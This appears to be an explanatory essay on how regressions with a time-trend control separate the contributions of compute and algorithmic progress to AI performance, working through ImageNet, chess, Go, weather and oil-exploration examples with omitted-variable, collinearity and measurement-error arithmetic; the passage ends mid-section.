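# Separating compute from algorithmic progress in AI performance: what a time-trend control can and cannot show

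## Performance, compute and the calendar year: what is being estimated

AI systems have improved over the past fifteen years for at least two reasons. Developers use far more computation to build them, and they have learned to get more out of each unit of computation through better network designs, training procedures and data. To estimate how much each reason matters, researchers usually gather a large number of published systems and fit an equation that relates each system's performance to how much computation it uses and the year it appeared. The year stands in for the quality of the algorithms, which nobody can measure directly. A year used in this way is called a time-trend control.

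### Compute and performance

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for hardware, software and infrastructure together.

Even in the strict sense, "compute" can refer to two quantities. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a network. For language models, researchers usually estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Compute per network pass is much smaller, because it counts only the operations needed to run one input, such as a photograph, through the network once.

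The choice between compute per pass and training compute often depends on what papers disclose. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked for both in papers on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Of 166 models, they could establish compute per pass for 62 and what they call hardware burden for 43. Hardware burden is the number of processors times their speed times the running time, a rough estimate of training compute. The choice of measure also affects the estimated effect of the year. If developers improve a network by training it for longer, training compute rises but compute per pass stays the same, so a regression on compute per pass will tend to attribute the gain to the year.

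Researchers measure performance in several units. The error rate is the fraction of test items a system gets wrong. Loss, the standard measure for language models, penalizes assigning low probability to the word that actually comes next, so lower is better. Many researchers prefer to convert benchmark scores to log-odds, so that a score y becomes ln(y/(1 − y)). Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so they flatten out at both ends as compute grows, and log-odds straighten the curve. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3.

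### The regression

Write p for performance, c for the base-10 logarithm of compute and t for the year. The basic regression is

p = a + b·c + g·t + error.

Each published system is one data point, and a, b and g are the values that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because c is a base-10 logarithm, the compute coefficient b is the difference in performance associated with a tenfold difference in compute between systems from the same year. The year coefficient g is the difference associated with one calendar year between systems with equal compute. When p is an error rate or a loss, both coefficients should be negative, and the comparisons below concern their size.

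In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on the logarithm of its training compute. They also included terms for the developer and for three successive release periods, instead of a continuous year variable. Ten times more compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds, which is equivalent to a score rising from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

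The error term in such a fit includes everything the equation leaves out, and it is large. Among models from the major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that one at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. Developers also chose how much compute to use rather than assigning it at random, presumably with some idea of how good their methods were.

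The year coefficient is also just a slope, which can be negative and may have nothing to do with algorithms. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that the drilling success rate in BP's offshore oil exploration rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power, but fell by 14 points a year at any given level of computing power. The rate fell over time because the easy wells were running out, surely not because BP's software was getting worse.

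### Elasticity, or gain per tenfold

In economics, the elasticity of performance with respect to compute is the percentage change in performance for a 1% increase in compute. The compute coefficient is an elasticity only when performance, like compute, is in logarithms. Otherwise it is the gain per tenfold increase in compute, in whatever units performance is measured. In computer chess, for instance, Thompson, Ge and Manso found a compute coefficient of 242 points on the Elo rating scale per tenfold increase.

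Thompson and colleagues ran their ImageNet regression both on the logarithm of the error rate and on the error rate itself. In the logarithmic version, the coefficient on compute per pass was −0.11, so ten times more compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.11), or about 0.78. An error rate of 30% becomes 23%, and 10% becomes a little under 8%. Halving the error rate takes more than 500 times the compute. In the version with the plain error rate, the coefficient was −0.06, so ten times more compute subtracts six percentage points from any starting point. An error rate of 30% becomes 24%, 10% becomes 4%, and 5% would fall below zero.

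The two forms fit about equally well within the range of the data but diverge outside it. When the same researchers projected the computation needed to reduce ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5%, this time using hardware burden as the measure, the logarithmic form gave 10¹⁹ billion operations and the plain form gave 10²⁷ billion.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, whatever the model's starting score. The resulting change in the score, however, depends on the starting score. Two papers' compute coefficients are comparable only if both papers measure performance and compute in the same way.

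### Four quantities from one fit

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the compute needed to match the performance of earlier systems. The regression gives a yearly rate for this fall. Each year adds g to performance at fixed compute, so if p is held fixed instead, b·c can fall by g, and c by g/b. Because c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the compute required shrinks each year by a factor of 10^(g/b). The units of performance cancel in g/b, so researchers can compare rates from quite different benchmarks.

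Suppose performance is measured in log-odds, a fit gives b = 1 and g = 0.4, and the compute of the best systems grows fourfold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, so each year extra compute adds about 0.6 to the log-odds and the time trend adds 0.4.

| Quantity | How to get it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute coefficient | b | 1 log-odds per tenfold of compute |
| Year coefficient | g | 0.4 log-odds per year |
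| Rate of algorithmic progress | 10^(g/b) | required compute falls 2.5-fold a year |
| Shares of total improvement | b × 0.6 against g | 60% compute, 40% the year |

One row of this table can change while others stay the same, though people often substitute one for another. If developers stopped adding compute, b, g and the rate could all stay as they are, while the year's share of the improvement would rise from 40% to 100%. If they instead increased compute tenfold a year, the year's share would fall to 29%, again with no change in how fast algorithms improve.

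The rate is also sensitive to b. With g held at 0.4, halving b to 0.5 raises the rate from 2.5-fold to 6.3-fold a year, because matching the same yearly gain then takes a larger increase in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows this sensitivity in real models. It combined many benchmarks into one capability score and estimated the score's slope on compute within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used a single training recipe. The LLaMA 2 slope implied that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 4-fold a year. The LLaMA 3.1 slope was 40% lower and implied a 20-fold fall. The paper's central estimate was 6-fold, with a range from 1 to 50.

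The shares depend only on the two growth rates. Each contribution is b times the logarithm of a growth rate, one for compute and the other for algorithmic progress, so b cancels when the shares are calculated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold. If the basic regression holds, algorithms account for 30% to 53% of the improvement at those rates.

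### Shapley shares

The shares in the table were easy to calculate because, in this equation, the contributions of compute and algorithms to the log-odds add up. The same calculation doesn't work for the score itself, or for an equation in which compute and algorithms interact.

Over five years in the same example, compute contributes 3 log-odds and algorithms contribute 2, so a system that starts at −2 (a score of 12%) ends at 3 (95%), a gain of 83 percentage points. How those points are divided depends on which contribution is added first. If compute is added first, the score rises from 12% to 73%, so compute gets 61 points and algorithms get the remaining 22. If algorithms are added first, the score rises from 12% to 50%, so algorithms get 38 points and compute gets 45. Compute's share of the gain is 73% in the first case and 54% in the second, and neither order is the right one, since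 developers did both at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, dealt with this problem by using the Shapley value from game theory. A factor's Shapley value is its credit averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Here compute gets the average of 61 and 45, or 53 points, and algorithms get 30, which makes the shares 64% and 36%. With three factors there are six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this is the only rule that satisfies certain reasonable conditions, such as that the credits sum to the whole and that interchangeable factors get equal credit. It is still a rule for dividing a joint product, and if the fitted equation is wrong, the shares will be wrong too.

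"Shapley averaging" can also refer to a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues use it to divide up the variation in scores across all the models in their sample, to explain why some models beat others, whatever their dates. Shared algorithmic progress accounts for only 3% to 10% of that variation, depending on the sample. Yet their period effect is 0.692 log-odds between the first period and the last, which means that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Both figures can be right because training compute differs by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and the 95th percentile of their models, so a factor of 7.5 explains little of the variation in scores.

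### Where the compute comes from

It is tempting to read "compute" as "hardware" and to conclude that a 60% share for compute means better chips did 60% of the work. They did much less. The training compute of a system is, roughly,

dollars of hardware in use × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training.

Because the three quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors do too, and the logarithms of those factors add up to the yearly growth in c. Only growth in the second quantity reflects better hardware for the money, while growth in the other two reflects decisions to spend more and wait longer.

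Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, made a similar split for leading models since 2018, using the number of chips and the speed of each chip in place of the two dollar terms. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. The product, about 3.6, is lower than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack different data. In logarithms, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute. In the worked example, that is about 16% of the total yearly improvement, out of the 60% that comes from compute. More recent figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020 and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold, compared with a gain of 49% a year since 2023 in chip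 performance per dollar.

Falling training costs can be misread for the same reason. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that drop came from cheaper operations, and the rest came from algorithmic progress, which reduced the number of operations needed. Separating the two also matters for forecasts, because budgets and training times may stop growing well before chips stop improving.

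This arithmetic is only as reliable as the estimates of b and g. In a regression of performance on compute alone, b may include gains from better algorithms, because later systems had both more compute and better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the two arrived together in their data and are hard to disentangle. The obvious remedy is to add the year to the regression and check whether the compute coefficient shrinks. On ImageNet it did not. The remaining questions are whether adding the year weakens the compute coefficient in general, and what either result would prove.

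## The ImageNet test: the compute coefficient stays the same

In the supplement to the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues added the year to their regression of ImageNet error on compute, and the compute coefficient stayed the same to two decimal places. Their 2022 revision used more models and a different measure of compute, and adding the year then shrank the coefficient by about a fifth. The results differ because compute and the year were not equally correlated in the two samples.

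### The data and the result

For the 2020 version, the researchers searched 1,058 papers on image, text and speech benchmarks and extracted the figures by hand. They took each paper's date from its preprint number, which contains the year and month. When a paper gave a network's size but not its number of operations, they estimated the operations from the size, using a line fitted to networks with both figures.

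The regression that includes the year covers 51 ImageNet models. It uses compute per network pass and measures performance as the base-10 logarithm of the error rate of the network's first guess.

| | Without the year | With the year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.51 (0.02) | −0.24 (0.08) |
| Compute coefficient | −0.11 (0.02) | −0.11 (0.02) |
| Year coefficient | not included | −0.04 (0.01) |
| R² | 0.43 | 0.55 |

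The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary between samples of this size. R² is the share of the variation between models that the equation accounts for.

At fixed compute, each year multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.04), or about 0.91, so if one network design gets 20% of photographs wrong, a design from a year later gets about 18% wrong. After eight years at that pace, the error rate has fallen by about half with no extra compute per pass. Adding the year to the regression raises R² by 12 percentage points but leaves the compute coefficient unchanged.

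### The ninth power, and three years for a tenfold

Thompson and colleagues express the compute coefficient as a power. They define performance as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles performance. In their regression, with the year held fixed, the error rate is proportional to compute^(−0.11), so performance is proportional to compute^0.11. Compute is therefore proportional to performance^(1/0.11), or about performance⁹. Doubling performance takes about 2⁹ times the compute, which gives the 500-fold increase for halving the error rate.

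They compare this with a lower bound from statistical theory. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so doubling performance takes at least four times as much data. The networks they consider have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters must also grow fourfold. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows 16-fold, or as the fourth power of performance. The comparison is a little loose, because the bound is for training compute and the regression uses compute per pass. Compute per pass grows only with the number of parameters, so by the same reasoning its bound would be the square of performance. The observed ninth power is therefore even further from the theoretical best than the comparison with the fourth power suggests.

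The other headline figure is that three years of algorithmic improvement lower the error rate as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase lowers the logarithm of the error rate by 0.11 and a year lowers it by 0.04, so matching the tenfold increase takes 0.11/0.04 = 2.75 years. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given error rate falls by a factor of 10^(0.04/0.11), or about 2.3, each year.

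The three-year figure is quite uncertain. The year coefficient has a standard error of 0.01, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. Even if the compute coefficient were exactly 0.11, the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute would then take between 1.8 and 5.5 years. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold fall in training compute over seven years, or tenfold in a little over four years, is within that range.

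### Why the coefficient did not move

An invented example shows when a time-trend control changes the compute coefficient. Suppose the true coefficients are −0.11 on compute and −0.04 on the year. In 2014 a laboratory publishes a small network with an error rate of 40% and a large one, with 100 times the compute, at 24%. In 2018 it publishes networks of the same two sizes, and better algorithms have cut the error rates to 28% and 17%. A regression of all four on compute alone gives the correct coefficient of −0.11, because each year has one small network and one large one.

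If we remove the large network of 2014 and the small network of 2018, error falls from 40% to 17% between the remaining two with 100 times the compute, and the coefficient becomes −0.19. Compute and algorithms are no more effective than before, but the larger network is now also the newer one, so the compute coefficient includes the effect of four years of better algorithms.

The omitted-variable formula generalises this. Start with the regression that includes the year:

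p = a + b·c + g·t + e,

where e is the error term. Then fit a second line through the same models, this time relating the year to log compute:

t = k + d·c + u.

The slope d is the number of years by which a model with ten times more compute is newer, on average, and u is whatever this line leaves unexplained. Replace t in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second:

p = (a + g·k) + (b + g·d)·c + (g·u + e).

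Least squares chooses its coefficients so that e is uncorrelated with both c and t in the sample, and u is uncorrelated with c. The combined leftover, g·u + e, is therefore uncorrelated with c as well, and that is exactly the condition that defines the slope in a regression on compute alone. So the compute coefficient without the year equals

b + g·d.

This is an identity as long as all the regressions use the same models, so it requires no assumption about how AI progress works. For the four invented networks, d is 0. The remaining pair are four years and two tenfold increases in compute apart, so d is 4/2 = 2, and the compute coefficient is −0.11 − 0.04 × 2 = −0.19, as found above.

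For the ImageNet regression, the formula gives −0.11 = −0.11 − 0.04·d, so d must be close to zero, though not necessarily exactly zero, because the published coefficients are rounded. Each 0.11 could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, so the two could differ by up to 0.01, and the year coefficient could be as small as 0.035. d is therefore less than about 0.3 years per tenfold increase in compute, in either direction, which means that a network with ten times more compute per pass was on average no more than three and a half months newer or older. Combined with the two R² values, these figures imply a correlation of less than about 0.2 between the year and log compute. Thompson and colleagues report neither d nor the correlation; both are calculated here from their published table.

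This is possible even though compute grew rapidly over the period, because researchers kept publishing small networks alongside large ones, and much of the growth in training compute came from using more chips for longer, which does not necessarily increase the compute needed for a single pass. In the revised paper's examples, AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days in 2012, ResNeXt-101 on eight for over ten days in 2017, and Meta Pseudo Labels on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 11 days in 2020.

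At the frontier, by contrast, the compute of the largest systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues. In a sample made up only of such systems, a tenfold increase in compute would come with about one extra year, so d would be near 1. If the two ImageNet coefficients also held there, a regression without the year would give a compute coefficient of 0.11 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.15, and adding the year would bring it back down to 0.11. This calculation is hypothetical, and it mixes growth in training compute with coefficients for compute per pass. But it shows that, with the same two underlying coefficients, adding the year can shrink the compute coefficient by more than a quarter in one sample and leave it unchanged in another.

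A coefficient of 0.15 would still be useful. It implies that the frontier's error rate halved each time compute grew about 100-fold. At tenfold growth a year, that takes two years, and the extra compute and two years of better algorithms together do lower the base-10 logarithm of the error rate by 0.3, which is a halving. But the coefficient would not predict the effect of using 100 times more compute with today's algorithms, which would cut the error rate by only about 40%.

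### What the unchanged coefficient establishes

The larger networks among these 51 models were hardly any newer than the smaller ones. For these models, the check therefore answers an objection that a sceptic would probably have raised to the original 0.11, that larger networks did better only because they were newer and had better algorithms.

The year coefficient is four times its standard error, so it would be wrong to conclude that algorithms contributed little. The result also gives no reason to expect the compute coefficient to stay the same in other samples when a time trend is added. That depends on d, which reflects which models are in the data, not how strongly performance depends on compute.

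The year also captures only the changes in algorithmic quality that everyone shares from one year to the next. If the groups with the most compute in 2017 also had the best methods that year, the 0.11 includes some of the benefit of those methods, and adding the year cannot remove it. A value of d near zero does not rule this out.

The sample is also small. A standard error of 0.02 gives a 95% interval for the compute coefficient of roughly 0.07 to 0.15, so halving the error rate could take anywhere from about 100 to about 20,000 times as much compute. The interval includes the hypothetical frontier value of 0.15. A researcher comparing estimates from two different samples of this size could easily miss a bias that large.

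Thompson and colleagues applied the check to only one benchmark and one measure of compute. They also ran regressions on hardware burden, their rough estimate of training compute, for ImageNet, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in text) and translation. Those regressions had between 13 and 33 models each, and unfortunately none included the year. Hardware burden counts the extra chips and days, so it probably rose with the year more steeply than compute per pass did. Adding a time trend would therefore have made a bigger correction there, although 13 models are very few for estimating two overlapping effects.

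The researchers gave two cautions about the year coefficient. First, it may mostly describe networks some way behind the frontier, in which case the best networks gained less from algorithms than the coefficient of 0.04 a year implies. Second, some algorithmic gains may need more compute before they work, so developers could not have had them just by waiting. The 2022 revision's separate regression on the best-performing models, the most efficient tenth, does not settle the first point because it left out the year. It gave a compute coefficient of 0.084, almost the same as the 0.082 for all models.

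### How the projections have fared

The ImageNet projections rest on the hardware-burden regressions, which do not include the year as a variable. In 2020, even the more optimistic of the two equations implied that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost around $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues presented these figures to show how much more efficient the field's methods had to become, and did not expect anyone to use that much compute.

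By the 2022 revision, the best error rate was 9.0%, and the projected increase in compute had fallen to 567-fold, at a cost of around $1 billion. To the nearest power of ten, 10²³ operations corresponded to an error rate of 11.5% in the original equation and 9.0% in the revised one. Two years of algorithmic progress presumably explain some of that improvement, but the researchers had also rebuilt their dataset, so it is hard to say how much. Such a projection can go out of date quickly even if the compute coefficient is right. If three years of algorithmic progress are worth a tenfold increase in compute, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of the 567-fold increase in a little over eight years.

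The same four researchers estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* that, if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach the 5% target by 2025, and that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. It seems that no system did. In July 2026 the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* was 91%, for CoCa, which the 2022 revision already listed as the best model. The leaderboard may be missing some results.

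This is weak evidence for the warning about compute, because there is no sign that anyone spent $1 billion on an ImageNet classifier and failed. The target is also suspect. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) cites estimates that up to about 20% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and that 15% to 21% of its images contain objects from several classes. A network can name something that is in the photograph and still get no credit. Bad labels can set a floor on the measured error rate that neither more compute nor better algorithms will lower, and neither of the two equations includes such a floor.

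### The 2022 revision

In the revised regression, the compute coefficient does shrink in magnitude when the year is added. Thompson and colleagues now had 80 ImageNet models and measured compute as the total number of operations in training. The compute coefficient was −0.082 (standard error 0.006) without the year and −0.065 (standard error 0.005) with it. The year coefficient was −0.022, and adding the year raised R² from 0.71 to 0.82.

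The omitted-variable formula gives d as 0.017/0.022, or nearly 0.8 years, so a model in this sample with ten times more compute was on average about nine months newer. The correlation between the year and log compute is nearly 0.5. The switch from compute per pass to training compute probably explains part of this, since training compute also reflects longer training runs. But the sample also grew and the period lengthened, and the paper does not report a regression on both the year and compute per pass for the new models.

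Both coefficients are a little over half their 2020 size, so their ratio hardly changed. About three years of algorithmic progress again match a tenfold increase in compute (0.065/0.022). The rate of algorithmic progress therefore looks more stable across the two versions than either coefficient.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that performance depends strongly on compute whether or not one accounts for better algorithms. That is fair, since the smaller coefficient is still 13 times its standard error. But adding the year to the regression weakens the dependence by a fifth if it means how much performance improves with more compute, and strengthens it if it means how much compute an improvement requires. With the year included, compute grows as performance to the power 15.5, up from 12.1, so halving the error rate takes about 46,000 times the compute instead of about 4,400 times. The higher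 figure assumes algorithms stay at a single year's level, while the lower one includes the effect of algorithms improving as developers scale up.

The revision also compares the field with individual families of networks, whose members share one design and differ mainly in size. Comparing within a family holds much of the algorithm fixed without a year variable, but the result depends on the family chosen. When compute is measured per pass, the EfficientNet family has a power of 12.3, very close to the 12.2 for the field as a whole. The NASNet family has a power of only 5.3, which would make extra compute look far more productive. Thompson and colleagues doubt that figure because, if it held at larger sizes, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any system had achieved. They suspect that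 small NASNets perform poorly for their size, which makes the slope between small and large ones steep.

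## When compute and the year rise together

Compute and year were almost unrelated among the 51 networks in the 2020 ImageNet sample, but in most records of technical progress they rise together. The more closely they do, the harder it is to separate their effects with a regression. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

### Two fits to the same data

Suppose a laboratory trains one language model a year, and its training compute grows fourfold each time, which adds 0.6 to the base-10 logarithm. Log compute is then c = c₀ + 0.6·t, where c₀ is its value in the first year. Substituting this into the basic regression gives

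p = a + b·(c₀ + 0.6·t) + g·t = (a + b·c₀) + (0.6·b + g)·t.

Performance therefore follows a straight line in time. The laboratory can measure the slope of that line, but the slope is a single number and there are two unknowns. If performance rises by 1.0 log-odds a year, all that follows is that 0.6·b + g = 1.0. Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this, including these two:

| | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
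| Compute coefficient, b | 1 | 0.5 |
| Year coefficient, g | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Yearly gain from compute, 0.6·b | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total yearly gain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rate of algorithmic progress, 10^(g/b) | 2.5-fold | 25-fold |

With a suitable constant in each, the two fits predict the same performance for every model the laboratory has trained, so no test on those models can distinguish them. More years of data would not help as long as compute kept growing at the same pace. Fits with b = 1.67 and g = 0, or with b = 0 and g = 1.0, would also make the same predictions. Compute's coefficient in a regression that leaves out the year cannot distinguish the two fits either, because the omitted-variable formula gives 1.67 under both.

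The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is even more sensitive to b here than when g is held fixed, because a lower b now comes with a higher g. Since g = 1.0 − 0.6·b, the exponent g/b equals 1.0/b − 0.6. If the estimate of b is only 20% too low, at 0.8 instead of 1, the rate rises from 2.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year. Collinearity can therefore cause a large error in the rate even when it is well short of perfect.

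### What the year costs in precision

In practice, some developers use more compute than is typical for the year, and some use less. Once the regression includes the year, these departures from the trend are the only evidence about b. The estimate then depends on whether systems with unusually high compute for their year also perform unusually well.

In a regression on compute alone, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/S, where σ² is the variance of the error term and S is the sum of squared deviations of log compute from its mean. Let R² be the share of S that a linear trend in the year accounts for. When the year is included, only the remaining (1 − R²)·S is available for estimating b, so the variance becomes σ²/((1 − R²)·S). Collinearity therefore multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − R²), the variance inflation factor, and the standard error by the square root of that factor.

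Thompson, Ge and Manso report the R² for several fields in their study of computing power. In that study, compute mostly means machine speed, such as chess positions examined per second, not training compute. The last two columns below are calculated from the first.

| Field | R² of log compute on the year | Variance inflation | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.74 | 4 | 2.0 |
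| Chess | 0.88 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 0.94 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.98 | 50 | 7.1 |

Small differences in R² have a large effect on variance inflation at the bottom of the table. The researchers' F statistic for weather forecasting implies an R² closer to 0.99 and a variance inflation of nearly 90. They also studied protein folding, where the R² is only 0.16, but they found usable figures for just five systems.

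The main regressions for chess, Go and weather have no time trend. In chess, a tenfold increase in compute goes with 242 more Elo points, with a standard error of 16. If adding the year left the scatter unchanged and multiplied the standard error by 2.9, the 95% interval would extend about 90 points either side of the new estimate, or from about 150 to about 335 if the estimate stayed at 242. For temperature forecasts three days ahead, a tenfold increase in compute goes with an error 0.33 degrees Fahrenheit smaller. The same calculation gives an interval from 0.05 to about 0.6 degrees, so the data would hardly show whether compute had a large effect or almost none. These intervals are rough because the samples behind the R² values differ somewhat from those in the performance regressions.

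Leaving out a time trend also affects the paper's main result, that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. The 94% is for three-day forecasts, but if compute and the year are as tightly correlated as the table shows, the year alone must explain at least 86% of the same variation. For chess, Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute 88% of the variation to compute and leave 12% for everything else, such as algorithmic improvement independent of compute. That 12% is better read as a minimum, because the 88% already includes any algorithmic gain that rose steadily alongside compute.

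### When the trend makes compute look stronger

The regression for BP's offshore drilling includes a time trend. It estimates a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute and a loss of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Controlling for the year raises the compute coefficient here. BP's computing power grew about 1.7-fold a year, so a system with ten times more compute was, on average, roughly four years newer. Four years of depletion subtracted about 57 points, more than the 43 that compute added. A regression without the year would have given a compute coefficient of about −14 points, wrongly implying that more compute made BP worse at finding oil.

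The sizes of these two coefficients are somewhat suspicious, though. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. If both slopes held throughout, compute would have added 228 percentage points to the success rate and depletion would have subtracted 294, but a success rate can change by at most 100 points. Large effects of opposite sign that nearly cancel are a common sign of collinearity.

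The stated standard error of 3 points is probably too small as well. The researchers do not explain how they removed the trend. If they had fitted the success rate to the year alone and kept what was left, little of it could have varied with compute, and the R² could not have been much above 0.06, but they report 0.85. It seems more likely that they subtracted the 14 points a year and then regressed the remainder on compute, which treats the 14 as exactly known. Estimating both coefficients at once would multiply the standard error by about four, to 12 points, and the gain from a tenfold increase in compute could then be from about 20 to 67 points.

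### Experiments, purchases and first differences

Thompson, Ge and Manso base their causal claim on engineering experiments and owners' spending, not on their regressions. They argue that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. The US weather agency, NOAA, for example, can test the value of doubling its computing power by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours, and it uses the results in decisions about funding new machines. They concede that the experimental evidence may be weaker for chess after 1997, because computing costs fell and developers may have been less careful to prove that more computing improved performance. Their second argument is that owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems. Because hardware prices kept falling, an owner who doubted the value of extra compute could have kept upgrading to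 newer hardware while spending less.

This is a good defence of the claim that compute matters, but it does not establish how much. The purchases are especially weak evidence of the amount, because owners would also have bought a new machine if they expected better software to come with it. Experiments can measure the size of the effect, but those the paper cites only partly agree with its regressions. The team behind the chess computer Deep Blue expected 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed, not far from the regression's 242. In protein folding, the Rosetta@home project kept its method fixed and used more computing on each protein. On the hardest class of proteins, a tenfold increase improved the results by 3% according to the paper's text, and by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to its table. Either figure is well below the regression's 6.7 points out of 100. The five systems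 in that regression include DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which surely owed part of their lead to better algorithms.

The paper's appendix also has a more conventional test. Two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so the researchers repeated the analysis in first differences, regressing the change in performance from one observation to the next on the change in log compute. If the observations are evenly spaced, a steady trend adds roughly the same amount to every change, so it ends up in the constant rather than the slope.

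| Field and unit | Main regression, per tenfold of compute | First differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo points | 242 (16) | 93 (55) |
| Go, Elo points | 246 (24) | 209 (37) |
| BP, percentage points | 43 (3) | 22 (10) |
| Protein folding, points out of 100 | 6.7 (1.5) | 7.5 (1.2) |
| Three-day forecast error, °F | −0.33 (0.02) | −0.21 (0.06) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Four of the five coefficients shrink, and the fifth is based on only four changes. The table leaves out forecasts four to seven days ahead, for which the coefficients fall from about a third of a degree to between 0.06 and 0.17 and are no longer distinguishable from zero. Thompson, Ge and Manso point out that the test is strict, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers may need time to make full use of a new machine.

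For chess, the choice between the two columns nearly reverses the conclusion. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while log compute grew by 0.14 a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute accounts for 34 of those points and leaves fewer than 4 for everything else. At 93 points, it accounts for 13 and leaves nearly 25. The lower estimate is doubtful because the first-difference regression has 82 observations while the main one has 31, and its typical error is 1,767 Elo points, ten times that of the main regression, so the data behind the two must differ in some way. Running old programs on new machines is a much better way to find out how much compute contributed.

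The Go coefficient holds up best, but the largest jumps in compute came with new algorithms. Go programs improved greatly after 2006 with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and in 2008 MoGo's developers combined it with supercomputers. Spending peaked again in 2016 with AlphaGo, which was also a new kind of program. First differences remove a smooth trend, but not algorithmic progress that comes in the same bursts as compute.

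### Errors in measured compute

Everything above assumes that researchers know how much compute each system used, but often they are estimating it. NOAA's figures are for the capacity of its whole computer system, not the number of operations used to produce one forecast. For AlphaFold 1, Thompson, Ge and Manso multiplied the compute of a similar system by four.

Random errors of this kind pull the compute coefficient towards zero, because part of the variation in measured compute is noise that has no effect on performance. If V is the variance of true log compute and M is the variance of the error, a regression on measured compute gives, on average,

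b × V/(V + M).

Suppose true log compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two. The error then multiplies the coefficient by 2.25/(2.25 + 0.09), or 0.96, which shrinks it by 4%.

Adding the year makes the loss much larger. The year accounts for the steady growth in true compute but not for the errors, since there is no reason to expect them to follow a trend. If the standard deviation of true log compute around its trend is 0.5, the multiplier becomes 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, a loss of 26%. A bigger sample would reduce an inflated standard error but not this bias.

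About eight years of models would have these spreads if compute grew fourfold a year, so fit A can show the consequences. If the true values are b = 1 and g = 0.4, the regression without the year gives a compute coefficient of about 1.5, which is too high because it includes some of the algorithmic progress. With the year, it gives 0.74, which is too low. A researcher who saw the coefficient halve might wrongly conclude that most of compute's apparent effect was due to algorithms. The year coefficient is 0.56 instead of 0.4, which keeps the total at 1.0 a year, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 5.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

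### Three estimates for language models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains three estimates of the compute coefficient that are in the same order. On the paper's capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

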